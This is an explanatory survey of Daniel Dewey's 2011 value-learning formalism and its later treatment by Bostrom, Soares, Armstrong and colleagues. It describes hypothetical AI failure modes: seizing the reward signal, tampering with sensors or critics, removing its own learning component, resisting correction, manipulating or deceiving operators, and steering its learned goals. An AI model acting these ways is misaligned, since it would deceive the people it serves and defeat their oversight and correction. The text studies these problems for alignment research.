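# Daniel Dewey's Value Learning and Its Influence on Alignment Research

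## What did Dewey propose in 2011, and why?

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system starts out unsure what goal it should pursue and learns this from experience. The usual alternatives are to write the goal down in full beforehand or to train the system to collect a reward signal. Daniel Dewey gave value learning an early mathematical form in a six-page paper in 2011. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, later adopted, changed and criticized his formula, while others worked on similar ideas without citing him.

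Dewey studied computer science and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and worked as a software engineer at Google before joining Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to a biography published with his TEDxVienna talk. In 2011 he was affiliated with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a San Francisco non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His paper, *Learning What to Value* (2011), is one of 26 short papers from a conference on artificial general intelligence at Google's headquarters that August. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) edited the proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence*.

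The paper starts from I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fare would then depend on the machines' goals. Dewey therefore asks what goal a designer could give a machine that may come to outthink its designer.

His machines are standard agents. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $y_k$ and then receives an observation $x_k$. The interaction history is the record of these actions and observations, written $yx_{<k}$ for everything before cycle $k$ and $yx_{\le m}$ for everything up to the agent's last cycle, $m$. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action. Dewey insists on what he calls an agent implementation, a physical object that follows such a rule for as long as nothing in its surroundings breaks or alters it. This matters because a physical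 agent can act on its own machinery and on the machinery that evaluates it.

### The reward maximiser

In reinforcement learning, each observation includes a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) described AIXI, an ideal agent of this kind that has unlimited computing power and acts in an environment it does not know. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits the history so far, gives more weight to those that short programs can generate, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but it shows what a reward-seeking agent would do if nothing limited its intelligence.

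Dewey uses a simplified version:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{\text{futures}} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

The bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle to the last. $P$ is the probability that the complete record will be $yx_{\le m}$, given the record so far and the action $y_k$. The sum runs over every possible future, and "arg max" picks the action that makes the sum largest. Dewey doesn't specify $P$ beyond calling it an "appropriate distribution". He also drops AIXI's built-in assumption that the agent will keep maximising reward forever. His agent has to predict its own later decisions the same way it predicts everything else, because something might interfere with them.

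Dewey thinks such an agent has reward as its final goal from the start, rather than picking up a goal from its environment. It may learn that other things are useful, but only as means to reward. Achieving human goals does not naturally produce reward, so the designers have to build that connection themselves, for example by having an operator press a button when the work is good. The agent then does better by its own formula if it can get the reward without doing the work, for instance by taking over the button.

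This gives the agent and its makers opposed interests, and Dewey argues that intelligence makes the conflict worse. A more intelligent reward maximiser serves people better as long as serving them is its best way to get reward, but it is also more likely to find another way. If the extra intelligence leads to an explosion of self-improvement, nobody may be able to contain the agent. He concludes that no amount of careful design will produce a reinforcement learner that works towards human goals when nothing forces it to.

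This failure is commonly called wireheading. An agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to encourage. Dewey calls it "self-rewarding" and warns that the familiar comparison with drug use is misleading. Pleasure sates people and makes them less active, but an agent that follows the formula would still have future rewards to secure after seizing the signal, so it would keep acquiring energy, space, time and freedom from interference. This reasoning applies to an agent that actually chooses by the formula. Whether systems trained with rewards come to choose that way is an empirical question.

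### The observation-utility maximiser

Dewey's first repair is to change what the agent adds up, and he credits Nick Hay's earlier work. Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2005) describes agents that maximise a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. His example is a robot that fetches pets. A turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider −10. One action brings a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, for an expected utility of 2. Another brings a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15 and a spider with probability 0.05, for an expected utility of 3.5. The robot takes the second action, although a turtle would be the best single result.

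Hay saw reinforcement learning as the special case in which the outcome of interest is the reward itself. He did not think this was the case people want, because they don't measure success by how much reward the agent received.

Dewey accordingly replaces the sum of rewards with a function $U$ of the whole interaction history:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{\text{futures}} U(yx_{\le m})\; P(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)$$

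Everything else stays the same. Calculating $U$ from the record alone requires estimating the probabilities of various states of the real world and averaging their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The calculation must account for unreliable sensors, use local observations to infer distant events, and distinguish between any two outcomes that differ in value to humans.

In the chapter's third footnote, Dewey argues that this agent would not tamper with $U$ as the reward maximiser tampers with its reward. The agent scores possible futures with its current utility function, not with whichever one it may have later. Suppose $U$ counts cured patients, and the agent could replace it with a function that gives every future the maximum score. A future in which the agent makes the swap and cures nobody scores badly on the current $U$, so the agent does not choose it. Dewey uses the same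 reasoning to show that the agent would not falsify its own memories. He finds sensor tampering "slightly trickier", but answers that evidence of it will appear in the interaction history, and a properly designed $U$ will then discount the sensors' reports.

Later proofs support Dewey's argument about self-modification. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent of this general kind will not choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain, so at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that essentially all best policies do so if the agent foresees what a modification would lead to and judges the future by its current utility function. They describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text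 interface and can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The command looks like a perfect move if the agent judges the future by the utility function it would have afterwards. Everitt and colleagues left the corruption of evidence to a companion paper, so their theorem does not support Dewey's argument about sensors, which still depends on someone designing $U$ properly.

Curt Welch had raised a blunter objection to a draft of the paper, in a Usenet thread that Tyler (2011) titled *Learning What to Value*. He argued that any such machine has to be built from hardware, and some of that hardware will calculate the value. One can then see the machine as two machines, one that calculates the value and one that picks actions to maximise the calculator's output, which brings back the wireheading problem. The paper's third footnote answers this for a machine that truly chooses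 by Dewey's formula, because corrupting the calculator does not bring about futures that score highly under the present $U$. But builders who aim for that machine might end up with one that maximises its calculator's output, and Dewey does not explain how they would avoid or notice this.

Giving up rewards also has a drawback, which Hay had already identified. An agent that values rewards can see whether it obtained them, because they are part of its observations, but an agent that cares about the state of the world has to infer whether it obtained what it values. The agent can check its predictions of the next observation in every cycle, but in general it has no such check on its beliefs about what it achieved.

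### The value learner

The observation-utility maximiser also needs its complete utility function at the outset, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning was that it seemed to make this unnecessary, and Dewey wanted to recover that advantage. In his conclusion, he quotes Hutter's remark that, outside special cases, designers know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. AIXI handles the unknown environment by weighing many candidate environments, and Dewey does much the same for the unknown utility function.

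The designer gives the value learner a pool of possible utility functions, together with a rule that assigns each of them a probability for any given history:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{\text{futures}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_{U} U(yx_{\le m})\; P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

$P_1$ is the same forecast as before, the probability of a complete history given the past and the action under consideration. $P_2$ is the probability that a particular $U$ is the right one, given that complete history. The inner sum multiplies the history's score under each $U$ in the pool by the probability of that $U$, then adds up the results. The designer decides what counts as evidence about the goal by writing $P_2$. The evidence carries no reward of its own, so Dewey expects the agent to have no reason to look for signs that its goal is an easy one.

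$P_2$ is based on the complete record at the end, including what the agent has yet to learn. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates why this is needed with a drone that must deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. If the drone judged its plans by its current 50/50 odds for the two destinations, giving up a little utility to learn the customer's location would seem wasteful. It recognizes the value of asking only because it scores each plan by what it will know afterwards.

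According to the same post, the inner sum as a whole is itself a function from histories to numbers. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser with a complicated $U$, and Dewey's argument against self-tampering also applies to it. Events can change which goal looks most probable, but the rule that connects events to goals stays the same.

### An illustration: tea or coffee

Dewey gives no worked example, so this one is invented. An agent has to bring its user a drink. Its pool holds two utility functions. $U_{tea}$ gives 1 to any history in which the user gets tea and 0 to all others, and $U_{coffee}$ does the same for coffee. Each function starts with probability 0.5. The agent may ask the user first, but the answer may be wrong. A user who wants tea says "tea" with probability 0.9, and a user who wants coffee says "tea" with probability 0.2.

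The agent will hear "tea" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it does, the probability of $U_{tea}$ rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If it hears "coffee" instead, the probability of $U_{coffee}$ rises to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. An agent that asks and then serves what the user named brings the right drink with probability 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for one that serves without asking. The value learner therefore asks, although asking adds no utility directly.

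If the agent also has a loudspeaker that can play either word in the user's voice, a reward maximiser that earns one point for hearing "tea" will play the recording, because that earns a certain point while asking honestly earns 0.55 on average. The value learner's history, by contrast, includes the fact that it played the recording itself. The loudspeaker would have produced the word whichever drink the user wanted, so a well-made $P_2$ leaves the odds at 50-50. Serving tea after the forgery therefore scores 0.5, the same as serving it without the forgery.

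All the protection here comes from $P_2$. Suppose a careless designer writes a rule that depends only on the word, not on where it came from. A forged "coffee" then raises $U_{coffee}$ to 0.89. The agent compares 0.85 for asking with 0.89 for playing "coffee" and serving coffee, so it forges the answer, even though the user still gets the right drink only half the time.

Dewey's fourth footnote sets a condition that excludes the careless rule. He states that as long as $P$ obeys the axioms of probability, the agent cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any possible utility function through its actions. He offers no proof, but the example illustrates the idea. Before it asks, the agent expects the probability of $U_{tea}$ to rise to 0.82 with probability 0.55 and to fall to 0.11 with probability 0.45. The average is 0.5, which is the current probability of $U_{tea}$. Asking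 will change that probability, but the agent cannot choose the direction. Under the careless rule it can. Before it presses the button, it knows that the probability of $U_{coffee}$ will end at 0.89, yet it currently assigns it 0.5, and no consistent set of probabilities allows both. Later critics examined how much safety this condition provides.

### The limits Dewey admits

Dewey calls the value learner an example framework and a direction for future work. He says it is not a full design for a safe ultraintelligent agent, and he expects that better frameworks exist. In the abstract of the April draft, which Tyler reproduced, he had concluded that value learners are in some ways less demanding to design than the alternatives. In the published abstract, he leaves out that comparison and says that value learners can learn any initially unknown utility function, as long as people give them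 an idea of what counts as evidence about it.

The formula also requires a search through every possible future, which no real machine can carry out, and shortcuts cause other problems. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead will want to modify itself to look one step less far ahead each time, so that its later self keeps working for the same period it cares about now.

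The largest gap is in the parts the designer has to supply. Dewey calls the design of the probability distributions and the pool of utility functions "crucial and non-trivial", but he proposes neither a pool nor a $P_2$. If the pool covers only tea and coffee and the user wants water, the agent will bring the wrong drink no matter how often it asks. $P_2$ is even harder to design, since it has to determine, for every history the agent might experience, what people's words and actions reveal about what they want.

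## What did Bostrom and Soares keep and change?

Dewey left the designer to supply both the pool of goals and the rule that connects evidence to them. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the proposal in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He kept most of Dewey's agent and reworked the part the designer supplies. A few months later, Nate Soares kept the aim of learning a goal but mostly dropped the probabilities over utility functions.

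### Bostrom's envelope

Bostrom uses the term "value-loading problem" for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to define happiness in the terms of a programming language, which are ultimately mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Timing makes this harder, because a machine that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent happiness, while a superintelligent one that already has other goals may resist attempts to change them.

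Bostrom finds problems with the other routes he considers. Writing the goal out in full might work for a goal as simple as calculating the digits of pi. Artificial evolution selects for whatever its fitness test measures, so the test would already have to contain the right values. A reinforcement learner gets better at predicting which situations lead to reward, but reward remains its final goal. Children acquire values from experience, but through inherited mechanisms that are probably closely fitted to the human brain. Programmers could install a simple temporary goal and replace it later, but the machine might by then be strong enough to stop them.

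A value learner does not need its final goal replaced, because that goal stays the same while the agent's beliefs about it change. Bostrom illustrates this with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper inside, and builds an agent whose final goal is to realise the values described there. The agent has not read the paper, but it can guess that a human author is more likely to have asked for less suffering than for plastic bags over every lake. Like Dewey's agent, it has a reason to find out more. It also has a reason to avoid irreversible steps, such as turning the planet into computer hardware, before it knows what the paper says. This caution depends on Bostrom's assumption that the agent starts out thinking the paper is likely enough to concern human welfare.

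### The formula and its missing definition

In the chapter's formal box, Bostrom presents Dewey's three agents in their original order and uses Dewey's notation for the first two. He introduces one as "what has been called an observation-utility maximizer". He leaves attributions to the endnotes and does not name Dewey in the running text, but the shared terms and equations clearly show Dewey's influence.

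He then changes what the agent evaluates. Dewey's utility functions score interaction histories, but Bostrom thinks it may be more natural to score possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. His value learner chooses

$$y = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{w} P(w \mid E y) \sum_{U} U(w)\; P(\mathcal{V}(U) \mid w)$$

Here $E$ is all the evidence the agent has when it decides, and $P(w \mid Ey)$ is the probability of world $w$ if the agent takes action $y$. $\mathcal{V}(U)$ is the statement that the utility function $U$ satisfies Bostrom's value criterion, which defines what the agent is trying to learn. So the probability of a utility function depends on the world, but in Dewey's formula it depends on the interaction history. This difference matters in later arguments about whether an agent can gain by steering its own learning.

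In the envelope case, the criterion could be "the utility function described on the paper at the moment of sealing". In any fully specified world, the paper has one text written on it. If that text describes a single utility function, $P(\mathcal{V}(U) \mid w)$ is 1 for that function and 0 for all others. The agent's uncertainty about values thus becomes uncertainty about a fact, which it can investigate like any other.

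Bostrom's main addition is the criterion, a separate definition of the right goal. Dewey's $P_2$ combined such a definition with a rule for judging every possible history as evidence about the goal. In Bostrom's version, the designer supplies only the definition, and the agent uses its general intelligence to weigh the evidence. This is less work for the designer, but everything now depends on the definition, so small mistakes in it are dangerous. If the criterion refers to the paper but not to a date, the agent can overwrite the paper with an easier goal. If the designer fixes the date by pointing to a clock, the agent may conclude that it can change the time by moving the hands. In practice there would be no paper, and the agent would probably have to infer people's values from something like their brains.

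Bostrom discusses three candidates for the criterion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, proposed an AI that pursues an initially unknown property called friendliness and treats its programmers' statements about it as fallible evidence. In Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" proposal, the AI does what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to. Paul Christiano's proposal defines the utility function as whatever a particular person, specified mathematically from brain measurements, would write down after working with unlimited computing power. Bostrom calls the last two "half-baked". He regards value learning as a research programme rather than an available technique, but thinks it may be the best solution if someone can make it work.

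The box also describes a problem similar to Curt Welch's two-machine objection. In an "actor–critic" system, one module chooses actions and another scores them. A capable enough actor may find that the easiest way to avoid low scores is to alter or remove the critic. Bostrom thinks designers can prevent this in a limited system by giving the actor no access to the critic, but that this would not stop a sufficiently intelligent actor.

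Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, wrote in *Superintelligence 21* in February 2015 that Dewey's paper was the main work on value learning in AI safety. One reader asked how anyone would put the probability distribution over utility functions into practice, and why those functions should include an adequate one. Another objected that children help with the goal they think an adult most likely has, rather than averaging over all the possible goals. He thought an agent that averaged would spread its effort across goals and serve none of them well.

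But averaging also protects against unlikely but serious mistakes. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that its user wants tea, in which case serving it is worth 1, and 40% sure that tea would make the user ill, in which case serving it is worth −10. Serving nothing is worth 0 either way. An agent that acts on the most likely goal serves the tea, for an expected value of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, while the value learner averages over both possibilities and serves nothing.

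### Soares's labelled outcomes

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with a machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. Adding prohibitions one at a time doesn't help much, because the machine still searches for the highest score and will switch to the closest method that nobody has forbidden.

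Soares draws an analogy with recognising cats. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but people can train a system on labelled examples. He therefore imagines a machine that builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about and takes the action that leads to the best one. People provide training data with labels for good and bad outcomes, and the machine adjusts its ratings to fit. He calls this inductive value learning. The machine has one set of ratings at a time, which more data will change, rather than a pool of candidate goals with a probability for each.

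This creates a difficulty that Dewey's agent doesn't have. In Soares's example, the machine currently rates a world full of animatronic figures that imitate happiness above a world of happy people. Suppose the ratings are 100 and 60. The machine predicts that more training data would reverse them and lead it to create the world of happy people. By its present ratings, continuing to learn is worth 60 and removing the learning component is worth 100, so it removes the component. Dewey's agent would keep learning, because it judges each plan by what it will know at the end.

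Soares classifies this as a matter of corrigibility, which means that a system does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Going back to Dewey's design would not be enough. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Soares wrote with Benja Fallenstein, points out that an agent uncertain about values would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework it learns with ($P_2$ in Dewey's design), even if that framework were flawed.

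Near the end of his report, Soares briefly brings back probabilities over utility functions. He mentions work by Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon on agents that do not know which utility function is the true one, and he compares the agents' problem to combining votes. Dewey's formula has this problem too, because it adds up scores from different utility functions, which must therefore be on a common scale. Suppose a designer gives coffee a score of 1,000 in one utility function and tea a score of 1 in another. The coffee function ranks outcomes just as it would if coffee scored 1, but even at a probability of 1% it adds 10 to the sum, while the tea function adds only 0.99. The agent therefore brings coffee to a user who almost certainly wants tea.

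### Diamonds and animatronics

Soares's labels apply to outcomes as the machine's world model describes them, and that model may change. In his example, programmers want a machine that produces diamond. They know physics at the level of atoms, so they label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model. The machine then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon. Under this model, all outcomes are equally worthless, so the machine's choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist.

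This is the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a world model. Soares credits it to Peter de Blanc, who studied a simple mathematical version in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc's agent has $m$ possible outputs and $s$ possible inputs. It describes its world as $n$ states, with an $n \times n$ table for each output that gives the chances of moving between states, and one $s \times n$ table that gives the chance of each input in each state. If the agent's goal is a list of $n$ scores, one per state, the list stops making sense once the agent adopts a model with a different set of states. The old and new models still share the same inputs and outputs. The LessWrong forum's entry on *ontology identification* uses a diamond-maker with unlimited computing power and a goal that seems perfectly precise,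 because the difficulty does not come from a lack of computing power or from the vagueness of human values.

Soares thought a machine might solve the problem by working out what its labels refer to and reattaching them whenever it finds a better theory, but he thought stating this formally would take new ideas. Dewey's formula refers only to the record of actions and observations, so it stays defined when the theory of physics changes. But the designer still has to specify how to estimate the state of the world from that record to calculate $U$, so the same problem arises in calculating $U$.

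A machine may also learn the wrong lesson from its labels. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to detect tanks among trees. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny one, and the program had learned to measure brightness. A machine trained on happy people rated highly and suffering people rated poorly may similarly learn to value human-shaped things that proclaim happiness. Nothing in the data rules this out unless some example shows an animatronic figure with a low rating. The machine would have to notice what its examples leave open and ask the programmers about it. But it might spend two weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asked whether brains are necessary.

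With a good model of people, the machine could work out which question matters. Soares therefore considers systems that model their operators, extract the operators' preferences and act on them, an approach related to inverse reinforcement learning. If such a system can influence its operators, it may give a high rating to manipulating them so that their preferences are easier to satisfy. Designers can't forbid all influence, because every question the machine asks affects the person who answers. The preferences also have to be about what actually happens, not only what the operator observes. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The machine can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe and spend the savings on making the operator's life better. The operator may prefer what they observe in that case, but would hardly prefer the outcome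 if they knew the truth.

### The record of credit

Soares's abstract describes systems that could "learn what to value", almost the title of Dewey's paper, but he does not cite Dewey. He cites Bostrom's chapter 12 for the argument that a powerful enough machine would take control of its reward channel. The research agenda does not cite Dewey either. Soares probably knew of the paper, since Dewey had been affiliated with the institute and another work from there, Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), had cited it. The only documented link between Dewey's paper and Soares's report is through Bostrom, though Soares may also have drawn on the paper directly.

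The reference list changed after release, when a reader commenting on the forum announcement, also called *The Value Learning Problem*, asked for a citation of his own paper on concept learning and got one. In May 2016, MIRI added a note to its announcement, *New report*, that an ethics workshop at the IJCAI-16 conference had accepted a revised version of the paper. The workshop's programme, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, lists Soares's talk. The revised abstract kept the mention of labelled training data and the phrase "learn what to value".

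Other people close to the institute did credit Dewey. Kaj Sotala, a MIRI research associate, presented *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* at an AAAI-16 workshop, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016). Sotala cites both Dewey and Soares in his first sentence on the value learning problem. The LessWrong entry on *value learning* credits only Dewey with suggesting the idea.

### Understanding values and acting on them

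Soares and Bostrom agree that a machine could know exactly what people want and still not pursue it. Soares compares such a machine to humans, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand human intentions easily, and he thinks the difficulty is motivating it to act on them.

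Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disagreed in a review that Grace's group discussed in *Superintelligence 20*. He considered understanding ethics one of the easier problems in AI, and saw no technical difficulty in getting a machine that understood human morality to follow it. He suggested choosing some admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. Because they are dead, the machine could not manipulate their preferences. One reader answered that if the instruction identified these people through books about them, the machine could rewrite the books. This is the problem of the undated envelope again, and a more careful criterion might avoid it. But Davis still assumes a machine that already wants to obey instructions as people intend them.

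Language models revived the dispute. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as well as humans do. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad fairly well when asked in ordinary language, so he concluded that this part of the problem was easier than they had expected. He did not claim that they had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that alignment was solved. Yudkowsky replied that a system can use knowledge of human values in its predictions without having those values as its preferences, and that MIRI had always been concerned with the preferences.

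The 2014 and 2015 texts support Yudkowsky on what Bostrom and Soares saw as the final obstacle, but they also support much of Barnett's argument. Soares called specifying values by hand "difficult if not impossible", and much of his report concerns machines that learn the wrong thing from labels. It describes a machine that might ask about the wind for weeks before asking whether happy-looking figures have brains, which a present-day language model doesn't need to do. Bostrom's argument about timing also made it seem unlikely that a system would represent human values in detail while its makers could still retrain it.

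A system's good answers about values do not show how it will act. Soares warned in 2015 that a system might pass every test and then pursue other goals if it knows that its operators are watching and that they disapprove of its preferences.

Developers could try to connect judgement and action by using a language model to score another system's plans during training. That system would then search for plans that the model scores highly, and a strong enough search might find some that people would not approve of, the equivalent of Soares's animatronics.

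## Can a value learner gain by steering what it learns?

Dewey claimed in his fourth footnote that an agent with consistent probabilities cannot purposefully make any candidate goal more or less likely. Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) does not discuss the footnote, but its examples show that consistent probabilities are not enough to prevent this. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cites Dewey for the idea that agents could learn values and thanks him, among others, for comments and help. He worries that an agent learning new values already has some, which affect what it wants to learn. It might ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or bribe them. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

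### Cake or Death

Armstrong's example, based on an Eddie Izzard sketch, is an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It gives a probability of 0.5 each to a utility function that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is right, and it will accept the answer completely.

In the naive version, the agent judges every outcome by the odds it has before it asks. If it hears "cake", it will bake one, which it scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1. Without asking, it would cause three deaths, its best option at even odds, and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

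The fix is to let the probability of each utility function depend on the world the agent ends up in, as in Bostrom's formula. In the world where the agent hears "cake", the cake function has probability 1 and the cake scores 1. In the world where it hears "death", the deaths score 3. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

Armstrong says in a footnote that Dewey mixes the two approaches, because he fails to distinguish between worlds when the agent cannot observe the difference. Dewey's agent still avoids the naive mistake. It asks its question because the answer will be part of its history, and $P_2$ depends on that history.

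The charge matters when something unobserved affects both the outcome and the right goal. Suppose the agent mails a cake to someone who accepts it only if cake is the right goal, and the agent never hears what happened. If there is an even chance that cake is the right goal, the cake is accepted and counts in half the possible worlds, so sending it is worth 0.5. A designer who multiplies the average utility of the history (0.5) by the average probability of the cake function (0.5) gets 0.25. Dewey's formula can give the right figure, but only if the designer calculates the utility under each function assuming that function is correct.

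Dewey's formula and Bostrom's share another fault. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and bake one, for a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays split 50-50 between cake and death, and three deaths still score 1.5. So it doesn't ask and causes the deaths, although it knows what the answer would have been. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

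### The condition Dewey needed

This case doesn't break the axioms of probability. In Dewey's terms, $P_2$ gives the cake function probability 1 after a history in which the agent asked and heard "cake", and 0.5 after one in which it did not ask. $P_1$ predicts that asking will produce "cake", so the agent can choose whether the cake function ends with probability 1 or 0.5. In the drinks example, forging an answer conflicted with the agent's current probability of 0.5 for coffee. But Dewey's formula never uses a current probability for a goal. It applies $P_2$ only to complete histories, and the axioms don't require the goal's expected probability to be the same for every action.

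The designer has to add that requirement. Armstrong states it as follows, for every utility function $u$ and every action $a$:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid a)\big) = P(C(u))$$

Here $C(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the correct utility function. The left side is the probability the agent expects $u$ to have after the action, and the right side is its probability now. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics", by analogy with the rule for ordinary beliefs that someone who knows tomorrow's evidence will convince them should already be convinced today. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must already give the cake function probability 1, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks. An agent can still learn from answers it cannot predict.

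This rule still leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it learns nothing about values, it will make three of the easy thing and expect to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose it also expects a reliable source to say that the hard option is the right one. If it listens, it will make one of the right thing and score 1, so it prefers not to listen. The first condition does not rule this out, because cake and death are equally likely to be the hard option and each keeps an expected probability of 0.5. But if cake is the easy option, listening lowers the probability that cake is right from 0.5 to 0.

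Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact $h$:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big) = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

An agent that meets this condition already treats the hard option as right and gains nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong did not know how to design one, and he thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

### An agent indifferent to changes in its values

His alternative gives up probabilities over utility functions. The agent pursues a single utility function $u$ until a signal tells it to pursue another, $v$. At that point its utility becomes

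$$v - E(v \mid \text{change}) + E(u \mid \text{no change})$$

plus constants left over from earlier changes. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on $u$ if it never changes and 3 on $v$ if it does. After the change its utility is $v - 3 + 10$, which it also expects to be 10. It therefore has no reason to block the signal or to provoke it. The "no change" case has to be possible, so the signal passes through a random device with a tiny chance of stopping it permanently.

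The drawback is that the agent pursues $u$ as if its values would never change. It will sacrifice anything it may value later for the smallest gain in $u$ now. Armstrong thinks this follows from indifference but may still be undesirable. He also mentions a paper on corrigibility, written with Soares and others, which objects that the agent may not preserve the machinery that updates its values and could build other agents without it. The agent also has no desire to find out what people want. Designers could add one, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

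### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong returned to agents with probabilities over goals in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), written with Leike and two other researchers from the AI company DeepMind. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability for every complete history. Its reward functions score whole histories, so this rule plays the same role as Dewey's $P_2$, and its agent maximises the same kind of sum as Dewey's.

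A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the candidates according to their probabilities. If no behaviour can do this, the process is unriggable. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter requirement:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $h$ is a complete history, and $\mu$ is an environment, which specifies how the world responds to whatever the agent does. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in, so the agent can learn what the right goal is but cannot affect it.

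Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

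Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The odds are 50-50 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because the environment alone does not determine which career is right. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks.

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets the point if its side loses. The process is unriggable because white and black remain equally likely to be the side the agent wants to win. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's condition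 about particular facts would exclude this, since for either result of the toss, the reversal switches which side the agent wants to win.

So Dewey's footnote describes a property that a designer has to build into $P_2$, and even that property does not prevent every kind of steering. The agent cannot steer its learning at all if its actions cannot change which goal is right. Bostrom's move from histories to worlds does not guarantee this, because a world includes the agent's actions, such as rewriting the paper in an undated envelope.

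Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. This offers only limited reassurance, because the matching uninfluenceable process may involve strange goals. In the example with independent parents, one of these goals is to maximise one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

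A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents would answer still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better whether the right career was banker or doctor.

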